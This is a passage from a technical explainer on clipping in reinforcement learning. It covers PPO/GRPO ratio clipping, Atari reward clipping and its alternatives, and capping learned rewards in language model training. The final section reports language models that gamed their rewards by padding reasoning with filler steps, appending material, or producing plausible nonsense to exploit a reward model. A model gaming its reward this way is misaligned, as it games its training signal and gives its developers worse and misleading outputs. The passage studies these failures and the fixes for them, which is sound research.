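Lower entropy is a particular problem when useful tokens disappear. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes an explanation from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, that the upper limit makes it easy to strengthen a token the model already favors but holds back an unlikely "exploration" token. DAPO's Clip-Higher strategy addresses this by raising the upper limit to 0.28 while keeping the lower one at 0.2. A token with a probability of 1% then keeps getting pushed up until it reaches 1.28%, and it can pass 50% in 16 batches instead of 22.

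This fits Park and colleagues' result, since a higher upper limit clips fewer rising tokens. Their analysis suggests that moving the lower limit closer to 1, which DAPO did not do, should also raise entropy, because it clips more falling tokens.

The developers of MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model released in June 2025, objected to the zero gradient itself. They noticed that words such as "However" and "Wait", with which a model begins to question its own reasoning, were rare in the base model. After the first update on a batch, these tokens had often passed the upper limit and contributed nothing to the remaining updates. Their algorithm, CISPO, clips the weight on a token's gradient but never removes the gradient. Without the clip, a token contributes

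r × A × ∇log π,

where ∇log π is the direction that makes the token more likely. PPO replaces this with zero when the clip applies. CISPO replaces r with its clipped value, which it treats as a constant. If a token from a good response has risen from 1% to 1.5%, its ratio is 1.5. With an upper limit of 1.2, PPO gives it no further push and CISPO gives it a push with a weight of 1.2.

CISPO's weight does not depend on whether the advantage is positive or negative. With random rewards, its upward and downward pushes therefore still cancel on average, and the bias that Shao and colleagues derived disappears. However, CISPO limits only the size of each push, so a token's probability can keep moving further when the program reuses a batch many times.

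Other researchers worry that rare tokens already have too much influence. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (May 2025) points out that the gradient on a chosen token's logit is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. This factor is 0.99 for a token at 1% and 0.10 for a token at 90%, so a few unlikely tokens can supply most of the update from a response. The paper proposes giving them less weight or updating on them separately.

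Both concerns can be right. In a choice between one token at 1% and another at 99%, the rare token appears about once in 100 samples with a push of 0.99, and the common one appears about 99 times with a push of 0.01 each. The totals are equal, but the rare token's total comes from a single response. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces an unlikely "Wait" that led to the right answer as strongly as an equally unlikely slip that made no difference. Any rule that protects or restrains rare tokens therefore affects both kinds. Larger groups of responses would help distinguish them, because averaging a rare token's advantage over more samples makes the result less dependent on luck.

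### Replacing the clip with a penalty

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, blame the clip for another problem, verbosity. Models trained on learned rewards often write longer answers because the reward favors length. Çağatan and colleagues argue that the clip makes this worse because it leaves the push toward higher reward unrestrained inside the allowed range and then removes the gradient outside it. Their method, CFPO, uses

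r × A − |A| × (r − 1)² / (2ε).

For a positive advantage A, the slope in the probability ratio r is A × (1 − (r − 1)/ε). With ε at 0.2, the slope is A at a ratio of 1, half of A at 1.1 and zero at 1.2. Above 1.2, the penalty outweighs the advantage term and the slope is negative, which pushes the ratio back down.

They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to follow instructions, using either the clip or the penalty. Both versions calculated advantages with RLOO, but only the clipped one appears in the table as RLOO. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's, as judged by another language model. Its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions.

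| Training method | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 |
| RLOO | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 |
| CFPO | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 |
| RLOO, no KL penalty | 16.4 | 8.2 | 44.1 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 16.1 | 11.6 | 54.2 |

The KL penalty is a separate term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The gap between the raw and length-controlled scores was 10.9 points for RLOO and 5.8 for CFPO with the penalty, and 8.2 and 4.5 without it. So CFPO roughly halved the part of the win rate that came from length, while lowering the raw score by at most about one point.

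This supports the penalty but does not show that the clip causes verbosity. CFPO removes the sudden loss of gradient, but it also weakens every update inside the allowed range, so the model changes more slowly. Çağatan and colleagues observed this slower start in their reasoning experiments. A model that changes less has less chance to learn that long answers earn more reward. It should also keep more of its earlier abilities, which is consistent with the IFEval scores. A clipped run might do equally well with a lower learning rate, or if stopped at the same distance from the starting model as the CFPO run.

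If this alternative were right, removing the KL penalty should have let the model drift further and become more verbose, but RLOO's gap narrowed from 10.9 to 8.2. Either drift does not cause the verbosity here, or results vary by a few points from run to run. CFPO's advantage appeared in both pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

CFPO's benefit for stability is clearer. In tests that reused each batch of mathematics responses, GRPO became unstable at around eight passes and collapsed in most settings by 16. CFPO remained stable for longer and reached similar accuracy. With only one update per batch, the two methods are identical because every ratio is 1, so neither the clip nor the penalty has any effect.

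## Reward clipping in Atari games: counting rewards instead of weighing them

Reward clipping changes the reward before the algorithm learns from it, so it can change which behavior scores best. The clip in PPO and GRPO leaves the reward unchanged and limits how quickly the policy can change in response to it. The best-known example of reward clipping is DQN, DeepMind's Atari agent, which was trained on the number of rewards it collected, regardless of their size.

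### One learning rate for every game

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wanted one network with the same settings to learn seven games (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). The reward at each step was the change in the game's score, and the sizes of these changes differ widely between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger errors and larger updates, so a learning rate that works for one game can be far too high or too low for another.

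During training, they therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. They still tested the agent on the real scores. The 2015 version of DQN limited rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect because Atari scores are whole numbers.

Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping rewards could affect their agent's performance because the agent could not tell rewards of different sizes apart.

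Later measurements show why unclipped rewards were a problem. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) measured the typical length of the gradient in each of 57 Atari games. Without clipping, the lengths for 95% of the games differed by a factor of more than a million. Clipping reduced this to a factor of almost ten thousand. Some variation remained because games also differ in how often they give rewards.

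### Dots and ghosts

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a short time, and each ghost eaten is worth twice as much as the one before. The point values below are from Arcade History's *Ms. Pac-Man [Model CX2675]*, a page on the Atari cartridge.

| What the agent eats | Points in the game | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|
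| Ten dots | 100 | 10 |
| A power pellet and four ghosts | 3,050 | 5 |
| A cherry | 100 | 1 |
| A banana | 5,000 | 1 |

The pellet and ghosts are worth about 30 times as much as the dots under the game's scoring, but only half as much as the dots after clipping. An agent trained on clipped rewards gains as much from a ghost as from a dot, so it should chase a ghost only when that takes no longer than eating a dot.

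In other games, clipping gives better and worse outcomes the same reward. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) gives the example of a version of Bowling with a single throw. After clipping, knocking down one pin earns the same reward as knocking down all ten, so any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal. A strike still earns the maximum clipped reward, but training gives the agent no reason to prefer it. In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, the clipped reward can favor the worse of two choices.

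### Indifference to catastrophe

Clipping is more dangerous when a large loss is possible. Suppose an action earns two separate one-point rewards but carries a 10% risk of losing 1,000 points. Its true expected value is

2 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −98.

After clipping, the loss counts as 1, and the expected value becomes

2 − 0.1 × 1 = +1.9.

The action raises the expected real score only if the risk of the loss is below 0.2%. An agent trained on clipped rewards would take it even if the loss were certain, because its total reward would still be 2 − 1 = 1.

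DQN's error clipping can distort the value of a rare penalty, but reward clipping hides the size of a penalty even when it is certain to occur. Larger batches and longer training do not help, because the algorithm never receives the penalty's original size.

An agent with clipped rewards can still learn to avoid a disaster that ends the game, because it would miss the rewards that would have followed. Suppose it earns one reward every ten steps and discounts future rewards by 1% per step. Its discounted future rewards then add up to about 10, so dying loses it ten times as much reward as losing 1,000 points, which is clipped to −1. Pohlen and colleagues note that most researchers also end a training episode whenever the agent loses a life, which makes it more cautious about dying. Neither effect makes it more cautious about losing points when the game continues.

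Atari games contain few such losses. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) describes one in Asterix, where the six-digit score counter resets at a million. The agent receives this as a reward of −1,000,000 in a single step, so the ideal policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. Clipping would change that reward to −1, and the agent would then do better to keep scoring. Someone who regards the reset as a fault in the counter might prefer that behavior, just as gradient clipping helps when an extreme value is a typing error.

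### Rescaling instead of clipping

van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called Pop-Art that controls the size of updates without discarding the size of rewards. It normalizes the targets that the network learns to predict. For each new target, Y, Pop-Art takes four steps.

1. It updates a running average of the targets, μ, and a running average of their squares, ν. The current spread is σ = √(ν − μ²).
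2. It adjusts the weights of the network's last layer so that the change in μ and σ alters none of the network's existing predictions.
3. It normalizes the new target to (Y − μ)/σ.
4. It trains the network's output toward this normalized target. To recover a value in game points, it multiplies the output by σ and adds μ.

Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network outputs 2 for some situation. Its prediction in points is 5 × 2 + 10 = 20. A run of large rewards then raises μ to 30 and σ to 20. Without the second step, the same output would now mean 20 × 2 + 30 = 70 points, although the agent has learned nothing about that situation. The second step changes the output to −0.5, so the prediction stays at 20 × (−0.5) + 30 = 20.

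The running averages include each new target before the network trains on it, so no single target can cause an enormous update. If each new target has a weight of 1 in 10,000 in the averages, the normalized target always lies between −100 and 100, however large the reward.

Pop-Art also leaves the agent's ranking of actions unchanged in principle. It applies the same μ and σ to every action, so the action with the highest expected value before normalization still has the highest afterward. Pop-Art's divisor, unlike GRPO's, does not depend on which outcome an action produced.

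### What changed without clipping

van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 games with Pop-Art in place of clipping. The table compares some of its scores with published scores for the clipped version.

| Game | With clipping | With Pop-Art | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,413 |
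| Bowling | 68 | 102 | 161 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

Because clipping gives ghosts and dots the same reward in Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt them and scored nearly twice as high.

In Time Pilot, learning from the true rewards led to a lower score than learning from clipped ones. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more over a whole game. Both agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so they effectively planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead. The large reward for the mothership fell within that period, but the points lost later by reaching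 a harder level mostly did not. Like clipping, discounting makes learning easier, and in this game clipping happened to offset the effect of discounting.

The Star Gunner result probably has a different explanation. The Pop-Art agent scored 589 points, while an agent that pressed buttons at random scored 664. An agent that had learned to pursue the true rewards should at least beat random play, so this one had probably failed to learn the game.

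Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was +0.4%. The paper also gives a mean difference of +34%, but the normalization formula in its appendix does not produce that figure from the raw scores. The formula divides by the gap between human and random play, which is very small in Video Pinball, so that game alone would lower the mean by about 315 percentage points and make it negative. The count and the median are more reliable, and they suggest that neither method was clearly better overall.

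The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward clipping either, because the Pop-Art version also removed the clip on errors. Still, the changes in behavior in Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot are what one would expect from differences in reward size.

### Squashing the value

Pohlen and colleagues kept the raw rewards and compressed the agent's estimates of value with the function

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

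It turns a value of 1 into 0.42, 100 into about 10, and 10,000 into 199. The network learns these smaller numbers. To compute a new target, the algorithm converts the estimate for the next situation back into points, discounts it, adds the reward and squashes the total:

target = h(reward + discount × h⁻¹(next estimate)).

The algorithm adds rewards in their original units before squashing the total, so one reward of 100 has the same value as a hundred rewards of 1, apart from discounting. If it squashed each reward separately, the single reward of 100 would be worth less. Because h always rises with z, a larger total remains larger after squashing. Pohlen and colleagues proved that squashing does not change the best policy in a deterministic game, where each action always has the same result.

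Their complete agent beat an average human in 40 of 42 games. It scored 211 in Bowling, compared with 161 for the human. But it also learned from human demonstrations and planned about ten times further ahead than earlier agents, so squashing alone doesn't explain these results.

In a separate test on six games, they removed only the squashing. Training remained stable, but performance was significantly worse. Replacing the squashing with Pop-Art also gave worse results. They suggest that the demonstrations may have disadvantaged Pop-Art, because training batches contained large rewards before the running averages had adapted to them. The test supports squashing over the other ways of learning from raw rewards, but it doesn't show whether squashing is better than clipping, because neither comparison used clipped rewards.

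In *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2019) added the same squashing function to an agent that also learned by imitating its own past successes. The agent's score in Ms. Pac-Man improved greatly, which they attributed partly to its ability to tell large rewards from small ones.

### When outcomes are random

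The proof that squashing preserves the best policy does not cover games with random outcomes. In those games, the agent averages values after squashing them, which is not the same as squashing their average. Pohlen and colleagues say in an appendix that the values it learns may then differ from the squashed averages. They prove that the method still converges if the discount factor is small enough, but for their squashing function it must be below about 0.02, and they used 0.999.

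*General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) shows how preferences can change, using a choice between two actions. The first always leads to a situation worth 1. The second leads to a situation worth 2/p with probability p and otherwise ends the game, so its average value is 2. An agent that maximizes average value should therefore choose the second action whatever p is.

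Suppose the agent compresses values with √(v + 1) − 1, one of the functions they consider. The certain action is then worth 0.41. If p is 1%, the other action leads to a value of 200 once in a hundred tries. This compresses to 13.2, for an average of 0.13, so the agent chooses the certain action. The function makes the agent risk-averse enough to choose the certain action whenever p is below about 15%.

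The bias reverses with losses, because the function compresses a large loss as much as a large gain. If the gain and any loss in the earlier gamble on two points arrive together and end the game, the squashing function of Pohlen and colleagues gives the following results.

| Risk of losing 1,000 | True expected value | Value with clipped rewards | Squashed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +1 | positive | +0.71 |
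| 1% | −8 | positive | +0.34 |
| 10% | −98 | positive | −3.4 |

In the column for clipped rewards, the gain and the loss are separate rewards, as in the original example. The squashed agent correctly refuses the gamble at a 10% risk but wrongly accepts it at 1%. It accepts any risk below about 1.8%, nine times the correct threshold of 0.2%. The squashed agent is therefore somewhat too willing to risk a disaster, but far less so than the clipped agent.

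This matters less in Atari than it would elsewhere, because much of what happens in these games follows predictably from the player's actions. It still matters somewhat, since an agent that sees only the last few screens cannot predict everything, and its own random exploration adds uncertainty. The proof for deterministic games would offer little reassurance in a task where accidents are rare and mostly a matter of luck.

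### Why counting often works

Schaul and colleagues compared reward clipping with Pop-Art, squashing and their own scaling method in a more advanced agent. Clipping gave a significantly higher mean score across 57 games than any of the others. Their explanation is that in many Atari games a player does well by collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. These games tend to give points for ordinary progress, so a player who survives longer collects more points.

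Clipping also gives the agent more frequent signals to learn from, since a small reward counts as much as a large one. An agent trained on raw rewards may learn little from the small rewards early in a game, even if it has to collect them to reach the larger ones.

The result is limited because Schaul and colleagues ran each game only once, and because a mean can depend on a few games with very high scores, as Video Pinball showed. They also say that clipping makes Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve. Skiing gives large negative rewards, and clipping removes the differences in their size.

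In another experiment, an agent trained on clipped rewards earned a higher true score in Ms. Pac-Man than one trained on unclipped rewards. The Pop-Art experiment had the opposite result. The two experiments used different agents, and the value of hunting ghosts depends on how well an agent can do it. Comparing the rewards for dots and ghosts shows which behavior the clipped objective favors, but the final score also depends on how well the agent learns.

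One of their agents learned ten estimates of value, five from clipped rewards and five from raw ones, with a different discount factor for each of the five. Before each game, a separate procedure chose which estimate to follow based on the true scores each had recently produced, so the agent could pursue clipped rewards in games where that worked and raw rewards elsewhere. With errors scaled so that no estimate dominated the training, it did much better than an agent with a single estimate, and the researchers attribute a good part of the gain to the clipped rewards. This method keeps the benefit of clipping for learning while judging the result by the real score. However, the agent must play enough games to discover which estimate does best, and a rare catastrophe might not appear in those games.

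### Later agents

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) reports that by 2021 squashing had become the usual method for Atari agents that learned from raw rewards. Agent57, then the state of the art, used it.

They also found that squashing and Pop-Art can both fail when rewards grow sharply within a game, because large rewards then drown out the small ones that an agent must earn first. They tested this with a game that starts as Pong and, once the agent has scored ten points, switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. The Pop-Art agent made little progress beyond Pong. As soon as it reached Atlantis, its σ rose so much that the learning signals from Pong became tiny. The squashing agent eventually made some progress in Atlantis, but both agents failed in a version of Pong where rewards doubled with every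 point scored.

Their alternative, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into parts that never exceed 1 in size. The first part covers the first point, the second covers the next two, the third the next four, and so on. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two parts completely and 87.5% of the third, so it becomes 1, 1 and 0.875. The agent learns a separate value for each part, then multiplies these by 1, 2 and 4 and adds them:

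1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.875 = 6.5.

The last step only multiplies and adds, so it also gives the correct average when outcomes are random. An agent that learned each part accurately would value the gamble with a 10% risk at −98. Spectral DQN made much more progress than the other methods in the two artificial games. In six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat both competing methods in three and lost to one of them in another.

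DreamerV3, a 2023 agent that learns a model of its environment, used several techniques to handle rewards of any size with the same settings. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested these techniques in PPO on all 57 games. The techniques made little difference when rewards were clipped. On raw rewards, they recovered most of the performance that PPO lost without clipping, but plain PPO with clipping still did slightly better.

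The technique that helped most was symlog, a stronger form of squashing:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

The squashing function turns 10 into 2.4 and 3,050 into 8.0. In PPO, it applies only to the network that predicts future rewards, and the policy still learns from rewards in their original units. This should do less harm than squashing the values an agent uses to choose its actions, because a poor prediction used only as a baseline doesn't change the expected update.

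This protection is incomplete because PPO usually also uses these predictions in place of some later rewards. If a situation leads to a reward of 1,000 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise, its average value is 10. A network trained to predict the average symlog value would learn 0.069, which converts back to only 0.07 points. An error of that size can affect the policy wherever PPO uses the prediction instead of the actual reward.

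## Capping learned rewards in language models to limit exploitation

Designers often train language models on scores from a second model, which predicts how much people would like a response. The highest predictions are often mistakes, so capping them can bring training closer to what the designers want. By contrast, clipping an Atari score discards real information because the score is correct by definition.

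### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

Researchers call this second model a reward model. They usually train it on human preference pairs, the same kind of data that DPO uses. In the standard method, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

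σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the same function as in DPO, known as the sigmoid. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of being preferred. Only differences between responses to the same prompt mean anything, because adding 100 points to all of them would change no prediction.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges to measure the true objective. It found that optimizing a policy against an ordinary reward model first raises the gold-standard score, then lowers it as the policy moves further from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from this finding.

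In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that only answer C has.

| Answer | Share before training | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Training usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

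(share before training) × e^(reward/λ).

With λ = 0.1, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82, mainly because A replaces B. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.02, C has 86% of the probability and average acceptability falls to 0.47.

Reward models are also least accurate on unusual answers like C. Training moves the policy toward responses increasingly unlike those the reward model learned from, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Selecting the top-scoring response out of many adds to the problem, because its score is likely to contain a large positive error. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model's predicted chance that a response would beat a reference response tracked a separate judge's verdicts up to about 80%, but less closely above that.

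### What a cap can block

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, warned that learned rewards might have "pathologically high values". One of its suggestions was reward capping, which limits the highest reward an agent can receive.

In the three-answer example, a cap of 0.54 makes C tie with A. The KL penalty then breaks the tie in favor of the answer that was more common before training. With λ = 0.02, A gets 96% of the probability and average acceptability reaches 0.88, better than either uncapped result. Without the penalty, training would not favor A over C. A higher cap of 0.60 leaves C ahead and gives an average of only 0.67, while a lower cap of 0.36 makes all three answers tie, so the model learns nothing.

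*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also identified the main limit of reward capping. A cap can prevent strategies with a small chance of an enormous reward, but it can't prevent a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it sees no mess. If a software bug gives it a reward of one million once in 1,000 attempts, the average reward from exploiting the bug is 1,000 per attempt without a cap and 0.001 with a cap of 1. Closing its eyes gives the robot a reward of 1 every time, which the cap doesn't reduce.

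According to the same list, designers might need to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. Capping each step's reward later proved insufficient for language models trained to reason step by step.

### Models that padded their reasoning

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5. A process reward model, which judges individual steps of a solution, added at most 1 for each step.

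Another model generated eight continuations from each step to produce training labels for the process reward model. A step was labeled correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing useful can easily get this label, since it doesn't prevent a correct solution.

The trained model learned to write many short steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps were a single word or an emoji. These scored 0.1 to 0.2, but any positive score adds to the total, so longer solutions were still worth more. One solution received a total reward of 146.42, compared with 5 for a right answer.

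Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. Let r_k be the score of step k in a solution with K steps, and let η be a chosen threshold. **Clip** replaces each score with

min(r_k − η, 0).

**Delta** replaces it with

- r_k − r_(k+1) for every step before the next-to-last,
- r_(K−1) for the next-to-last step,
- 0 for the last step, where the reward for a right answer takes over.

Suppose a three-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. A padded version writes the middle step three times, so its scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. The table gives the total step reward with a threshold of 0.85.

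| Step reward | Three steps | Five steps, padded |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.65 | 4.25 |
| Each score capped at 0.85 | 2.50 | 4.10 |
| Clip | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A cap on each step barely reduces the gain from padding, because every extra step still earns something. Clip also subtracts the threshold, so a good step earns zero and a repeated weak step adds another penalty. Under Delta, the intermediate scores cancel:

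(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.8) + 0.8 = 0.9.

Delta's constant total still leaves some incentive to pad. PPO credits a step only with the rewards from that step onward, and Gao and colleagues proved that under Delta these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for a right answer. So if a filler step scores 0.95 and a necessary one 0.8, training still slightly favors the filler at that point. Applying Clip first can remove this advantage, because all steps above the threshold then count the same.

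The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set in percent. "Greedy" means that the model always chose its most likely next token.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Right answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

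Training with raw step scores made the model worse than it was before. Clip and Delta prevented this, but the step scores then added little benefit beyond rewarding right answers. Across six models, using Clip and Delta together changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with rewarding right answers alone.

Gao and colleagues also tested simpler remedies on artificially padded solutions. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step sometimes gave the padded version a higher reward than the original, and so did dividing the reward by the number of steps.

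### Bounded rewards that models still exploited

*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of by the sum of its step scores. Both solutions in the padding example would then score 0.8. When the paper's experiments used the sum, a model learned to write only "thinking" steps and never solve the problem.

Capping the total reward doesn't always prevent exploitation, however. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. The number of steps per solution still rose steadily on average, because adding easy steps raises the average score. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, adding two trivial steps that score 1 raises their average from 0.73 to 0.84. Without strict rules on answer format, some models reached the maximum reward of 1 within 50 to 100 training steps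 by appending extra material to their solutions.

The training algorithm can also undo the limit on rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that earned a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. As with Delta, the step rewards canceled out, which kept their total bounded. But GRPO divided them by their standard deviation, which enlarged even tiny differences. The most extreme advantages were typically 5 to 9 in either direction, enough to dominate training.

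Some developers avoid step rewards. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model without a process reward model, partly because such models can introduce reward hacking at each step, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Another option is to use step rewards only early in training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before giving a final result. Its process reward rose while its reward for results fell. Lowering the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. On one difficult task type, the agent then improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 when it trained on results alone.

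### A ceiling that flattens gradually

Fu and colleagues studied rewards for whole responses. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response's score r with the score r_ref of a response from the model before reinforcement learning:

reward = σ(r − r_ref).

Under the standard model of preferences, the reward is the predicted chance that a person would prefer the new response. It stays between 0 and 1, and its slope shows how strongly it encourages raising the score further.

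| Score above the reference | Reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The slope is steepest where training begins, since the new and reference responses initially come from the same model. At 6 points above the reference, the slope is about 100 times smaller. Unlike a hard cap, the function still gives different scores different rewards, but the model gains little by pursuing extreme scores.

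To compare methods, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO for one epoch. A separate language model judged its answers against its answers from before reinforcement learning. The win rates below correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
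| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of centered score | 47.6% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Training on the raw reward score led to severe reward hacking. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one model produced technical-sounding nonsense about "celestial gardens". Training with plain clipping did no better, and it more than tripled the length of answers.

This is probably because the clip's limits moved with the policy. If the average score rises from 2 to 8, an upper limit one point above it rises from 3 to 9, so the model can keep gaining by exploiting the reward model. Fu and colleagues found that a fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking, which supports this explanation. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum also uses moving limits, but these can only move apart, which shrinks the reward for a given improvement. With this rescaling, the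 win rate fell during a second epoch, while with PAR it stayed fairly high.

The table compares final models, so the weaker methods look worse than they would with early stopping. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main advantage is that training can continue longer before quality falls, which makes the choice of stopping point less critical.

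They also attribute much of the benefit to PPO's critic, the network that estimates future rewards. Very large rewards make its training unstable, and a bounded reward prevents this. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Under GRPO, a Llama model's win rate ended at about 62% with PAR and 52% without it, while a Qwen model did slightly better without PAR (84% against 81%).

GRPO's division by the spread of rewards may also explain the smaller effect. Two responses 4 and 6 points above the reference differ by only 0.016 in PAR's reward, compared with 0.381 for responses at 0 and 2 points. In a group of two, GRPO scales both gaps to about the same size, which cancels much of the reduction the sigmoid was meant to provide.

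### Adding several rewards

Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed taking the logarithm of the sigmoid:

reward = log σ(r − r_ref).

This reward can't exceed zero, but it has no lower limit. When a response scores well below the reference, the reward falls by about one point for each point the score drops, so a terrible response still gets a much lower reward than a poor one.

The formula comes from the goal of making each response more common in proportion to its chance of being "good", meaning better than the reference. Suppose two responses have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of being good. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10. The log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01, which better reflects how little the responses differ in their chance of being good.

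The logarithm is especially useful when designers add rewards for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives each response's chance of beating the reference on each quality.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Sum of raw scores | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Uneven | 99% | 45% | 4.39 | 45% |

The responses are equally good by raw score because great helpfulness makes up for poor harmlessness. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the transformed reward favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. This assumes that judgments of the two qualities are independent for a given response.

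Adding PAR's rewards would also favor the balanced response in this example, but because each reward has a floor of zero, a high reward can offset a severe failure. A response with chances of 99% and 1% would earn 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, the same as one with chances of 50% and 50%. Adding log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the chances, which gives about 1% for the first response and 25% for the second, so the log-sigmoid separates them.

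Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on a small PaLM 2 model. It improved results at every strength of the KL penalty and reduced the common shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. As the reference, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the original model's scores on each prompt for helpfulness, and refusals such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made results worse, since a fixed ceiling can be too low for one prompt and too high for another.

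The log-sigmoid did much worse than PAR in Fu and colleagues' comparison. Its unbounded penalties may have made PPO's critic less stable, although Fu and colleagues did not test this separately. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) used GRPO, which has no critic for large penalties to destabilize. It compared several functions of a judge model's probability as rewards, and the logarithm gave the best improvement.

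### When extreme errors defeat the KL penalty

A KL penalty already discourages policies from pursuing strange responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a cap is also necessary depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. The paper treats each reward as the sum of true quality and an error. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

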